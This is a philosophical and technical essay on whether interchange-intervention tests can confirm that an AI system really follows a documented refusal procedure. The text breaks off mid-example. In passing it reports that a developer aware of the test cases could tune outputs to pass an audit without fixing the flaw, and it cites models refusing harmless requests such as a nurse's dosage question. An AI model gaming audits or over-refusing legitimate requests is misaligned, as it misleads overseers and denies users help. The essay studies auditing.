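# Can structural tests verify that an AI system carries out a documented procedure?

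## What it takes to check that a system follows its documented steps

AI companies publish documents about how their systems decide what to do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls one of these, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Parts of it resemble a set of steps. OpenAI explains that every instruction carries an authority level, and that the model should prioritize the instruction with more authority when two conflict. A hard safety boundary therefore applies to a request for help making a bomb, while a user who asks for a roast will generally get one because the policy against abuse has less authority.

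The Model Spec describes how a model should behave. A developer makes a stronger claim when it says that its system actually follows a documented procedure, meaning a sequence of steps such as judging whether a request is harmful and refusing if it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and calls for independent auditors to do this with access to information that companies keep private. Some claims are easy to verify. For example, an auditor can check whether a model can translate Finnish by giving it Finnish text to translate. A claim about steps is harder to verify because two systems can give the same answers by different steps.

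### A refusal rule and a keyword filter

Take a small procedure with two conditions.

- H: the request is harmful.
- E: an authorised exemption applies.
- Refuse if H is true and E is false. Otherwise answer.

One such exemption is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives qualifying security professionals versions of the company's Claude models with fewer automatic blocks on hacking-related work.

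Suppose that a developer documents this procedure but ships a cruder filter, which refuses any message containing a word from a list ("bomb", "malware", "poison") unless the sender's account is on a list of cleared accounts. An auditor writes a hundred test requests, in which every harmful request happens to contain a listed word and no harmless one does. The filter gives the same hundred answers as the documented procedure would, so it passes. But it would refuse someone who asks which rat poison is safe around dogs, and it would help a swindler who writes politely and avoids the listed words.

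The auditor ran a behavioural test, which looks only at inputs and outputs. A better set of requests would catch this filter, but it might not catch one with a longer list of words or one tuned on requests like the auditor's. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a system whose inside the auditor cannot see. They also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

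More queries do not always help. One program might judge whether a request is harmful and then look up whether the user is exempt, while another looks up the exemption first and judges harm only for users who have none. Both would refuse exactly the same requests, so no behavioural test of refusals could tell them apart, however many queries it used. The difference matters if the developer has also promised to count harmful requests from exempt users, because the second program never judges those requests.

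In real models, a refusal can reveal little about whether the model distinguished a risky request from a harmless one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one model, Minerva-7B, on 124 pairs of requests, each with a risky request and a harmless control. The model complied with both requests in 59 pairs. In another 20 it refused both out of caution, although only one of them warranted it. So in 79 of the 124 pairs, about 64%, the model's choice to comply or refuse gave no sign that it had told the two requests apart. This is a single, fairly small model and the share will differ in others, but the difficulty is general.

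There is still a strong case for behavioural tests as a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they give concrete evidence about the actual system under audit, work whatever is inside it, and produce results that are faithful to how it behaves in practice. Outputs are the right thing to check if the only worry is whether people get bomb recipes, but an auditor needs other evidence when the claim is about how the system produces its outputs.

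### Three things that "procedure" can mean

In a commercial AI product the documented steps could be located in three quite different places.

The documented steps could be a routine inside the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns text into a reply. On this reading, the model itself works out whether the request is harmful, and the result leads to the refusal.

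The documented steps could be a pipeline of software around the model. For example, a classifier (a program, often a smaller model, that sorts messages into kinds) screens the request, another program looks up the account, and ordinary code determines whether the reply is sent.

Or they could be a process inside the company, carried out by employees who read applications, grant exemptions and write down their reasons.

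One product can mix all of these. Anthropic restricts its models' output with classifiers, but it gives some users access to models without that restriction after staff manually vet them for organisational legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. Here people determine E, a database presumably stores the result, and a classifier supplies something like H. The model that writes the replies may carry out neither step. An auditor who searched that model for the exemption rule would be looking in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for this kind of mistake, in which somebody assesses one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole system or organisation.

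The evidence an auditor needs depends on the kind of procedure. For a company process, it includes governance records and interviews with staff. For a software pipeline, it includes source code and logs that show whether the code ran. Sending queries from outside is not enough even for a pipeline, since, as Casper and colleagues note, an auditor who can only send queries cannot study an input filter separately from the model behind it. An auditor with access to the source code can read the steps, because a programmer wrote them down.

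Trained weights are the hard case because nobody wrote the steps into them. Training adjusted the numbers until the outputs were good enough, so a document that describes the resulting routine is at best an informed guess. Full access to the weights does not remove this difficulty. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about such a model, since we can write out all its arithmetic. We still lack a description in terms such as "harmful" and "exempt". The same problem arises in the software pipeline, because the classifier that is supposed to supply H is usually a trained network too, and its label "harmful" is only the name its developers gave to an output.

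### Activations, causal models and interventions

A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can produce the next word. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change from one request to the next. The activations at one layer and one position in the text form a list of, say, 4,000 numbers, which researchers call a hidden state. If the model carries out the refusal rule, something in these lists ought to work as H and something as E.

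To make "work as" precise, researchers write both the rule and the network as causal models. A causal model, in the version of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from the values of other variables. The refusal rule has an input X (the request, including a line in which the developer's software states whether the account has clearance), two intermediate variables H and E, and an output R. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false,

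$$H = f(X), \qquad E = g(X), \qquad R = H \cdot (1 - E).$$

R equals 1, meaning a refusal, only when H is 1 and E is 0. The network is also a causal model. It has thousands or millions of variables, one for each activation, and the network's arithmetic serves as the mechanisms that relate them.

An intervention overrides a mechanism. To hold H at 1, a researcher replaces f with a constant, so that H no longer depends on the request, and lets everything downstream run as usual. E still comes from the actual request. Sending a different message, by contrast, could change H, E and many other things at once. An intervention shows what one variable does when everything else that feeds into the output stays the same. Researchers can rarely run such experiments on brains or economies, but a researcher who has a model's weights can set any activation to an exact value.

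A structural test uses interventions to find out whether a system's internal states affect one another and the output as the steps of a procedure would. Geiger and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a causal model in which inputs connect directly to outputs. Unlike a behavioural test, a structural test checks the intermediate variables H and E.

To run one, the tester needs to know which part of the hidden state should count as H. Networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and to use each neuron for several concepts, so testers can't rely on a single neuron to represent H. They instead use an alignment map, a function φ that translates the network's activity into the variables of the procedure. The common form converts the 4,000 numbers of the hidden state into 4,000 new numbers without losing information, so that one or a few of the new numbers can represent H. A simple choice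 is a rotation, which describes the same points using different axes. Testers usually have a computer search for the rotation that works best.

### One swap, worked through

The tester borrows a value from a run in which H should be 1, because the network has no labelled "harmful" variable that she can set directly. In this method, called an interchange intervention, she runs the system on one input, the base, and replaces an internal state with the value that state has when the system runs on another input, the source.

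Suppose the base question is "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" and the source question is "How do I build a pipe bomb?", both from accounts without clearance. Under the documented procedure, the knife question has H = 0 and E = 0, so the system answers it. If we replace its H with the bomb question's value, H = 1, and keep E = 0, the rule gives R = 1 · (1 − 0) = 1. A system that follows the procedure should then refuse to explain how to sharpen a knife.

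On the network the tester goes through the corresponding operations.

1. She runs the bomb question and records the hidden state $h^s$ at the chosen layer.
2. She runs the knife question up to the same layer and records $h^b$.
3. She translates both with the alignment map, into $\phi(h^s)$ and $\phi(h^b)$.
4. In $\phi(h^b)$ she overwrites the number that stands in for H with its counterpart from $\phi(h^s)$, and leaves all the others alone.
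5. She translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, puts it into the network in place of $h^b$, and lets the run continue.

If the network now declines to talk about knives, the swap matches the procedure. If it explains about whetstones, the swap does not.

One odd refusal proves little, so the tester repeats this with many pairs, and the pairs should not all be of the same kind.

| Base request | Source of H | The procedure predicts |
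|---|---|---|
| harmless, no exemption | harmful request | refusal |
| harmful, no exemption | harmless request | answer |
| harmless, exemption applies | harmful request | answer |
| harmless, no exemption | another harmless request | answer |

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on methods for locating such variables, defines it as the fraction of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap agrees with the procedure's. Suppose a tester makes 200 swaps and the outputs match in 184. The accuracy is 184/200, or 92%. All counts in this worked example are invented.

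How good 92% is depends on what else could have produced it. Swapping an idle state, meaning a part of the network that has no effect on anything, leaves the output unchanged, which counts as a match wherever the procedure predicts no change, as in the bottom two rows of the table. If the procedure predicts no change for half of the 200 pairs and the network handles the base requests correctly, an idle state scores 50%. Geiger and colleagues note the limiting case, in which base and source are the same input and the accuracy is just ordinary input–output accuracy. Pairs that predict no change have some value, but they should not give an idle state a high score.

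Which 16 swaps fail also matters. Suppose they are exactly the swaps that put a harmful source into a base with an exemption, and that in each case the network refuses where the rule predicts an answer. The state then behaves like a refusal switch, which turns refusal on whatever the exemption. Such a switch would pass the other 184 swaps, provided that no source request had an exemption of its own. The tester would have found R and labelled it H, with 92% of swaps passing. This confusion is a real possibility in trained models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at one position in the text cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at another position cluster by whether the model refuses.

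Accuracy is a looser, graded version of the requirement set by causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one under interventions. Roughly, the requirement is that two ways of applying an intervention give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result into H, E and R. The second is to translate the intervention first, apply it to the refusal rule and let the rule run. If the results agree for every intervention that the translation covers, the rule is an exact abstraction of the network. Accuracy compares only outputs, so *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it takes no account of the procedure's variables, mechanisms or causal graph beyond the output they produce under intervention. No theory sets a pass mark. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the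 case at hand and allow that, for safety reasons, some inputs may require a perfect match.

### Two ways in which a pass could mislead

Even if the tester's pairs are varied, the exemption cases match, and the score is close to 100%, the developer's claim could still be false.

The match may be a product of the alignment map. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how with a thought experiment. An experimenter starts with a language model that gets English verbs right ("the key is", "the keys are") and adds one neuron that registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one. The experimenter then chooses an alignment map with an axis at 45 degrees between this idle neuron and the direction in the hidden state that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

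Some arithmetic shows what a swap along that axis does. Let the idle neuron g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", as in the paper, and let the verb direction n be −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, which are invented values. The map replaces g and n with

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The base is "The man next to the counter", with g = −1 and n = −0.5. The source is "The woman next to the counter", with g = +1 and n = −0.5. Both subjects are singular. The tester takes u from the source, which is 0.5/√2, and keeps v from the base, which is −0.5/√2. Translating back gives

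$$n = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{2} = +0.5,$$

and the verb comes out plural. By swapping in a woman the tester has made the model write "are", as though it had a rule that ties plural verbs to female subjects. It has no such rule. The map carried a difference in g over into n, along a path that the model never uses when it runs by itself. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, an apparent variable made by joining a state that tracks the input to an unrelated state that moves the output. A network that refuses on keywords, and that also happens to hold an unused trace of harmfulness, would be open to the same treatment.

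A rotation is among the simplest alignment maps, so banning complicated maps does not remove the problem, but it does help with a worse one. Geiger, Harding and Icard define what it means for a system to implement, or carry out, a procedure relative to a class of permitted maps. They discuss a proof that, under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if all maps are permitted. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network.

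The match may also be real while the states represent something other than harm and exemption. A network might have two internal states that combine as the rule specifies, on pathways it uses all the time. One responds to topics such as weapons, drugs and hacking. The other responds to any sentence that claims official permission, including one the user typed. If the tester's harmful requests are all about those topics, and the only claims of permission are genuine, every swap matches. The network then has the causal organisation of the documented procedure, meaning the pattern of which states change which others, but it judges neither harm nor authorisation.

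The method doesn't prevent this, because the tester supplies the names. In the standard construction that Geiger and colleagues set out, the map assigns each internal state the value that the procedure has on the input that produced that state. Any activity that arises on a request the tester has marked as harmful therefore counts as "H = 1". The tester then uses swaps to check whether states with these labels have the right effects, but the swaps cannot show that "harmful" was the right word. They can show that the labelling is inconsistent, for instance when a harmful and a harmless request produce the same activity in the part assigned to H.

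Using requests that separate topic from harm would partly solve this problem. Examples are a harmless question about the history of the chemical weapons treaties and a harmful request on an unrelated topic, such as one for a letter that will talk a confused relative out of her savings. Pairs built from such requests would expose the topic detector. But the pattern "on if this and not that" is very common. A thermostat that heats the house when the room is cold and the holiday switch is off has it too, so finding the pattern in a system does not show that any part of the system represents harm.

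Philosophers have long disputed whether a system's states must represent the right things for it to implement a procedure. Some hold that they must, following Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer a minimal notion of implementation, which requires only the right causal organisation, given a suitable class of maps between the system and the procedure. They add that a claim of implementation can be true in this sense without explaining much.

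## The same machine under two readings: Rescorla's argument against structuralism

Structuralism is the view that a physical system's causal organisation is enough for it to implement a computation. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of this view. On his account, a system implements a computation when its parts affect one another in the pattern that the computation specifies, whatever the parts consist of or stand for.

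If structuralism is correct, a structural test that covers enough cases can fully confirm a developer's claim that its system carries out a certain procedure. Rescorla (2013) rejects structuralism in *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation*. He argues that implementing a computation sometimes requires semantic properties (what a state means or refers to) as well as causal organisation. If he is right, two systems could have the same causal organisation and pass the same structural tests, although only one carries out the procedure.

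### Chalmers's account

Early theories of implementation treated the whole state of a system as one undivided item, like the position of a dial. Chalmers instead uses a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of components, each with its own value. For example, the refusal rule's state is a list [H, E, R] in which every component is 0 or 1. At each clock tick, the rule's equations compute a new value for every component from the request and the values before the tick. If the state is [1, 0, 0], R becomes 1 at the next tick.

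To implement this automaton, a system needs a distinct part for each component and a mapping that translates each part's states into 0 or 1. The translated states must change as the equations require, even in situations that never come up. For example, if the part for H were at 1 while the part for E was at 0, the part for R would go to 1. Without this condition, a system could qualify because its states happened to change in the right sequence once. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used weak conditions of that sort to argue that implementation is trivial.

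Interchange interventions test these what-if conditions directly, because they put a part into a state that it would not have entered by itself. Geiger and colleagues note that combinatorial state automata fit easily into their framework, with the components as variables, and they consider their definition of implementation true to the spirit of Chalmers's. Their definition uses an alignment map as the mapping, so a network can implement an automaton without having a separate group of neurons for each component.

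None of this depends on the letters H, E and R, so the thermostat with a holiday switch implements the automaton just as well as a chatbot does. Structuralists accept this consequence. Chalmers writes that "all that matters is the pattern of causal organization of the system" (quoted in Rescorla, *A Theory of Computational Implementation*).

### An elevator that never moves

Rescorla's 2014 paper on his own theory of implementation includes a counter-example that doesn't involve meaning. An architect gives an engineer the specification for a two-floor elevator. It lists four states (door open or closed, on the first or second floor), four buttons (open, close, up, down) and a rule for each combination. For instance, if the elevator is on the first floor with its door closed and someone presses "up", it goes to the second floor and the door stays closed.

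The engineer builds a box that cannot move. It has a door, the four buttons and a red light that is on for "first floor" in the specification and off for "second floor". The architect steps inside and presses the button to close the door, and the door closes. She presses "up", and the light goes out. The engineer gives the structuralist explanation that the causal structure of the box mirrors the specification, but the architect fires the engineer anyway.

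A structuralist could say that the two machines have the same formal structure and that floors are mentioned only to help the reader. Rescorla grants that a mathematician may see no important difference between the machines. But an engineer uses this kind of specification to describe a physical thing, and being on the second floor is part of the description. Rescorla finds many such specifications in textbooks and robotics. One for a traffic light has a state in which the light is green in the north–south direction, and one for the robot car Junior has a state in which the car waits at an intersection until it can cross safely.

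The obvious repair is to specify what the inputs and outputs must be and let the causal pattern define only the states in between. Rescorla calls this bounded structuralism and agrees that it gives plausible results for some machines, such as a vending machine he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The machine accepts 5- and 10-cent coins and gives out nothing, a Coke, or a Coke with 5 cents in change. Assuming a Coke costs 15 cents, three internal states are enough.

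| State | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | nothing, go to S2 | nothing, go to S3 |
| S2 | nothing, go to S3 | Coke, go to S1 |
| S3 | Coke, go to S1 | Coke and 5 cents, go to S1 |

Saying that S2 means "the customer has paid 5 cents" adds nothing to the table. Any state counts as S2 if a 5-cent coin leads to it from S1, a 10-cent coin then releases a Coke, and it fits the other rows in the same way.

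This repair does not work for the elevator, because its internal states are positions in a building. A structuralist could still count "being on the first floor" as an input or an output. Rescorla replies that the particular physical states, rather than the pattern, would then determine which procedure the machine carries out.

In an audit, whether a structural test is enough depends on which of these machines the refusal rule resembles. If H is like S2, any state with the right causes and effects counts as H, and a structural test can find it. If H is more like "on the first floor", a state could have the right causes and effects and still not be H.

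### Euclid's algorithm in base 10 and base 13

Rescorla's argument about meaning uses instructions that mention what a machine's states represent. In the 2013 paper, he draws his counter-examples from computer science and discusses Scheme programs and machine models. In the 2014 paper, he works through an example from a standard textbook by Abelson and colleagues, a machine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's algorithm. It has three memory registers, called a, b and t, and works as follows.

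1. If b holds zero, stop. The answer is in a.
2. Otherwise, divide the number in a by the number in b and put the remainder in t.
3. Copy b into a, copy t into b, and return to step 1.

Suppose someone enters "15" and "10". Dividing 15 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, so the registers now hold "10" and "5". Dividing 10 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, so the machine stops and prints "5". This is correct because 5 is the largest number that divides both 15 and 10.

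Now imagine a physical duplicate of this machine in a society that writes numbers in base 13. There "15" means one thirteen plus five, which is 18, and "10" means 13. The duplicate goes through the same states and also prints "5", but the greatest common divisor of 18 and 13 is 1.

| Registers a and b | Numeral the machine puts in t | Correct remainder in base 10 | Correct remainder in base 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
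| "15", "10" | "5" | 15 ÷ 10 leaves 5 | 18 ÷ 13 leaves 5 |
| "10", "5" | "0" | 10 ÷ 5 leaves 0 | 13 ÷ 5 leaves 3 |

The duplicate gets the first remainder right by luck. At the next division it should write "3" and continue through remainders of 2, 1 and 0 until it reaches the answer 1, but it writes "0" and stops. With Rescorla's own numerals, the error comes at the first division. The machine divides "115" by "20" and writes "15", which is the right remainder in base 10. In base 13 these numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, and the right remainder is 5.

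The program requires the machine to put the remainder of one number divided by another into t. The machine in the base-10 society does this, but its duplicate does not. The two are physically identical, so they have the same internal causal organisation. Having the right causal organisation is therefore not enough to carry out this program.

The machines differ in how the people around them use numerals. Rescorla holds that a system's relations to its social environment sometimes help determine whether it implements a computation, a view he calls anti-individualism about implementation.

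The people in the base-13 society would soon notice that a machine built for ten digits has no rule for the three extra digits they need. This doesn't answer Rescorla's argument against structuralism, because they would be making the same complaint he does, that the machine does not carry out the program.

A more serious objection is that computers never deal with numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a common assumption, the formal-syntactic conception, that computation manipulates symbols based on their form, not their meaning. If that is right, we should rewrite the program to mention only numerals. "Add 1" would become "replace the decimal numeral m with the decimal numeral m+1", and both machines would follow it equally well.

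Rescorla replies that the rewritten instruction is a different instruction. "Add 1" does not depend on notation, so a decimal machine and a binary machine can both obey it, while the rewritten version applies only to machines that use decimal numerals. Computer scientists write many programs in terms of numbers, and he thinks philosophers would need an excellent argument before telling them to stop. He can also accept that form alone causes the machine's behavior, since what anyone means by "15" doesn't affect the voltages in either machine. The dispute is about whether a description of the machine is true, and a description can mention facts that have no effect on the registers.

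I find it hard to say who is right about arithmetic machines in general. But rewriting a procedure in purely formal terms is much less attractive when the procedure is "judge whether the request is harmful; if so, refuse". The formal version would be something like "enter state 17 on any text in this set, and refuse after state 17". No user or regulator wants to be assured of that, and a developer who published the original sentence made a claim about harm.

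### One gate, two refusal policies

The same difficulty arises in simple electronics, without any arithmetic. A gate with two input wires and one output wire can be built so that its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If a company puts this gate between two classifiers and the code that sends replies, what the product does depends on what high voltage stands for.

| Inputs | Output | If high means "harmful" and "refuse" | If high means "safe" and "answer" |
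|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | both flag the request: refuse | neither flags it: answer |
| high, low | low | only the left one flags it: answer | only the right one flags it: refuse |
| low, high | low | only the right one flags it: answer | only the left one flags it: refuse |
| low, low | low | neither flags it: answer | both flag it: refuse |

Under the "harmful" reading, the product refuses a request only when both classifiers flag it, while under the "safe" reading the same gate makes it refuse when either does. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests the left classifier flags 60 and the right one flags 50, including 20 that the left one also flags. The product then refuses 20 requests under the "harmful" reading and 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 under the "safe" reading.

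A structural test of the gate alone cannot distinguish the two policies. The gate is an AND of the two flags under an alignment map that translates high voltage as 1, and an OR under one that translates it as 0. The two maps are equally simple, and every swap matches the procedure under both. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that because some systems implement several computations at once, meaning helps determine which computation a system performs.

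An auditor would trace the wires. If high output triggers the code that sends a refusal, she can rule out reading high output as "answer". She also needs to check the inputs, because high voltage there could still mean "safe", and the product would then refuse exactly those requests that both classifiers label safe. A wiring mistake could cause this even if the gate itself worked perfectly.

### Rescorla's alternative and the structuralist reply

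Rescorla's own theory is that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the system. He writes a model as a list ⟨S, I, δ, s₀⟩, where S is a set of states, I is a set of inputs, δ is a rule that gives the next state for each state and input, and s₀ is the starting state, if there is one. The system must be able to be in every state in S and receive every input in I. Whenever it is in state s and receives input i, it must move to δ(s, i). Barring interference or malfunction, it must also start in s₀.

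Chalmers has a similar rule for transitions, but a structuralist requires only that the system have *some* states that follow the rule. Rescorla requires the system to have the particular states that the model specifies, such as being on the first floor or storing a numeral that represents 15.

People settle which states a model specifies by how they use it, just as cooks settle what "add salt" means. Whether someone added salt is then an objective matter. Where usage doesn't settle whether a program's "register a" means one physical place in the machine or an address whose physical location changes, Rescorla thinks we can simply stipulate which. A tester of the refusal rule should likewise say before the test whether H must be in one place for all requests or may move between layers, since letting it move makes the test easier to pass.

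Rescorla holds that only some computations need representation. An ordinary elevator can follow its specification although its states represent nothing, but Euclid's algorithm, as the textbook states it, does need representation. So does the refusal rule, because its instruction mentions a judgement about harm. Rescorla agrees with structuralists that the right causal organisation is *necessary*. A clear failure in a well-aimed structural test therefore counts against the developer on either theory, but only a structuralist would take a pass to settle whether the system carries out the procedure.

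Rescorla's theory is less useful as a guide to testing. He does not define "accurately describes" in simpler terms, arguing that scientists manage without such definitions of "force" or "virus". That is a fair defence of a philosophical theory, but it gives an auditor no procedure for finding out whether a state represents harm.

Chalmers answered his critics in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012). According to Rescorla, he acknowledged that a program in a high-level language usually does not specify the exact states and transitions. He also saw some merit in allowing only natural groupings of physical states to count, and considered requiring a single causal mechanism behind each type of transition. These restrictions would exclude many contrived mappings, but they would not distinguish the base-10 machine from its duplicate, because physically identical machines have the same natural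 states and mechanisms.

A structuralist's easiest reply is to allow two notions of implementation, one that requires only the causal pattern and another that also requires the right kind of states. Rescorla sees no need for this. He says that anyone who wants to describe only the pattern can write a model with abstract states, and a working elevator will implement both that model and the original. But he is willing to grant the two notions for the sake of argument, provided that nobody treats his as unimportant. If both sides accept this, they disagree little about the two machines. Both machines have the causal pattern of Euclid's algorithm, but only one computes greatest common divisors for its users. An auditor can accept this and ask whether the developer claimed only that the system has the causal pattern or also that its states are of the right kind.

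Other critics of Chalmers think implementation requires more than formal structure, but not meaning. Miłkowski, in *Beyond Formal Structure*, argues that Chalmers's model of computation is too limited for cognitive science and that a better abstract model would not be enough. A theory of implementation must also cover the causal structure of physical computers, which the models of computability theory leave out. André Curtis-Trudel, in *Implementation as Resemblance* (2021), holds that a system must resemble an architecture that has causal and spatiotemporal features as well as mathematical ones. Both proposals work better for the elevator example than for the numeral example. The two numeral machines share all their internal physical features, so describing those features in more detail would reveal no difference between them.

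In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan labels the opposite extreme "Hyper Representationalism" and describes it as the received view. On this view, theories in cognitive science explain behaviour by states that have their content essentially, so a state with different content would be a different state. If H were such a state, a topic detector in the same causal position would be something else, not an inaccurate version of H. Rescorla's argument needs only the weaker claim that some programs have instructions that mention what the states represent.

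### Whether users and surroundings can supply the meaning

A structuralist can also answer by counting more of the surroundings as part of the system. A farmer who types "15" has counted fifteen sheep in the base-10 society but eighteen in the base-13 society. If we include the farmers and the sheep, the two systems no longer have the same causal organisation, and perhaps the wider pattern explains the difference without any appeal to meaning. Shagrir discusses this type of objection under the heading "Externalism Without Content".

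The reply has some force because it includes a real causal difference that the original account left out. It also requires broader tests, since tests on a model's activations stay inside the original boundary. If a state's meaning depends on the people and things at the other end of a causal chain, an auditor has to examine that chain too, including who labelled the training data and what the software does with the output.

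One difficulty with relying on the wider pattern alone is that a pattern, however large, does not determine what its parts are. We could replace the sheep with coins and the farmers with coin-counting machines, and keep every causal relation the same. Insisting on sheep means requiring particular things at the ends, which Rescorla criticised in the elevator case.

The other difficulty is that farmers can miscount. If fourteen sheep sometimes cause a farmer to type "15", that link is part of the wider causal pattern along with the correct ones, and the pattern alone does not distinguish it from them as an error. Yet we would like to say that "15" still means fifteen when the farmer miscounts. We need some further standard to separate the links that give the numeral its meaning from those that are mistakes.

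### What fixed inputs and outputs leave open

Auditors usually know what a machine's inputs and outputs mean. Requests arrive in a language such as English or Finnish, the people who typed them know what the words mean, and auditors can recognise a refusal. This removes most of the ambiguity in the examples above. An auditor doesn't have to wonder whether a user's "15" is in base 13, and one who has traced the gate's inputs and outputs knows which policy it applies.

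Geiger and colleagues also assume that inputs and outputs already have their content, and ask how the states in between get theirs. One natural answer, which they call functionalist, is that a state inherits its content from the variable whose causal role it plays. This works well for the vending machine. Once we take the inputs to be coins and the outputs to be drinks, S2 can hardly mean anything except that the customer has paid 5 cents.

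Fixing a machine's inputs and outputs does not always settle what its internal marks stand for, even in arithmetic. A version of Euclid's machine could read and print ordinary decimal numerals but calculate with marks on an internal tape, two for every unit. For "15" and "10" it makes 30 marks and 20 marks. Dividing 30 by 20 leaves 10, dividing 20 by 10 leaves 0, and the machine turns the final 10 marks back into a printed "5". The 30 marks could stand for fifteen, in a notation that uses two marks per unit, or for thirty, in a procedure that doubles the numbers at the start and halves the result at the end. Doubling two numbers also doubles their remainder, so both descriptions predict the same output for every possible swap of the marks between runs.

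The choice of description hardly matters here, because the machine finds the greatest common divisor under both, but it can matter a good deal for harm. The numeral "15" has a conventional value that anybody can look up, while a request has no such value for "harmful". Even after an auditor settles what the words of the request mean, she still has to decide for herself whether H should be 1, or take that label from someone else.

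Suppose a company trains its model on requests that hired reviewers, working quickly from a short guide, have sorted into harmful and harmless. The reviewers mark a nurse's question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller as harmful. The trained model has an internal state that activates for requests like the ones they marked as harmful and leads the model to refuse. When another nurse asks the same question, the state activates and the model refuses.

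The state is wrong about the nurse's request if it represents "this request is harmful", but right if it represents "a reviewer would mark this request". Its causes and effects are the same under both readings, and everyone agrees about what the nurse asked and that the model refused. But under the first reading the system followed the documented procedure and made a mistake, while under the second it followed a different procedure correctly. To choose between the readings, an auditor needs a reason to count the refusal as an error in the state itself, which requires criteria for when a state represents something.

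## A small network that judges whether two pairs match

A structural test is easiest to follow on a system with only a few numbers and a task whose terms nobody disputes. In one such task, from animal psychology, an experimenter shows a subject two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the subject judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two squares match two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair are identical. A square and a circle match a smiling face and a frowning one, because the objects in each pair differ. Two squares do not match a smiling face and a frowning one.

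Researchers call this the hierarchical equality task, since the subject has to compare the results of two comparisons. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons and other primates have not. Two-year-olds can do it only if someone gives them explicit symbols. Some psychologists concluded that the task needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalise on it.

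The obvious procedure has three steps.

1. Compare items 1 and 2.
2. Compare items 3 and 4.
3. Compare the two results.

To keep the arithmetic small, let each item be 0 or 1. If a square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, the procedure is

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

C = 1 means that the pairs match.

### A network built by hand

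Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote down a network that follows this procedure. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output unit. Each unit adds up the values in the row before it, multiplied by weights, and replaces a negative total with 0 (an operation called ReLU). With u for the units in the first row and v for those in the second, the weights give

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\\
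u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), & u_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),\\
v_1 &= \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - u_4), & v_2 &= \text{ReLU}(u_3 + u_4 - u_1 - u_2),\\
v_3 &= \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2), & v_4 &= \text{ReLU}(u_3 + u_4),\\
y &= \text{ReLU}(v_1 + v_2 - 0.99v_3 - 0.99v_4).
\end{aligned}$$

If items 1 and 2 are the same, u₁ and u₂ are both 0. If the items differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. The units u₃ and u₄ do the same for items 3 and 4. Let *a* = u₁ + u₂ and *b* = u₃ + u₄, so that *a* = 1 when the first pair differs and *b* = 1 when the second does. The rest of the network then computes

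$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99a - 0.99b\big),$$

where y = 0 means "match" and any positive number means "no match".

| First pair | Second pair | Total before ReLU | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same (a = 0) | same (b = 0) | 0 | 0 | match |
| different (a = 1) | same (b = 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| same (a = 0) | different (b = 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| different (a = 1) | different (b = 1) | −1.98 | 0 | match |

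The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With plus signs, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) produces 1.98 and the answer "no match", although the values differ within both pairs. The network would then accept only inputs in which the values are equal within both pairs, and it would get 4 of the 16 inputs wrong. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a larger network for the same task, and its output formula subtracts both terms.

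### Two swaps

To test the network against the procedure, the tester needs an alignment map. She can let the first two units in the first row stand for B₁, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if not. The other two units in that row stand for B₂ in the same way.

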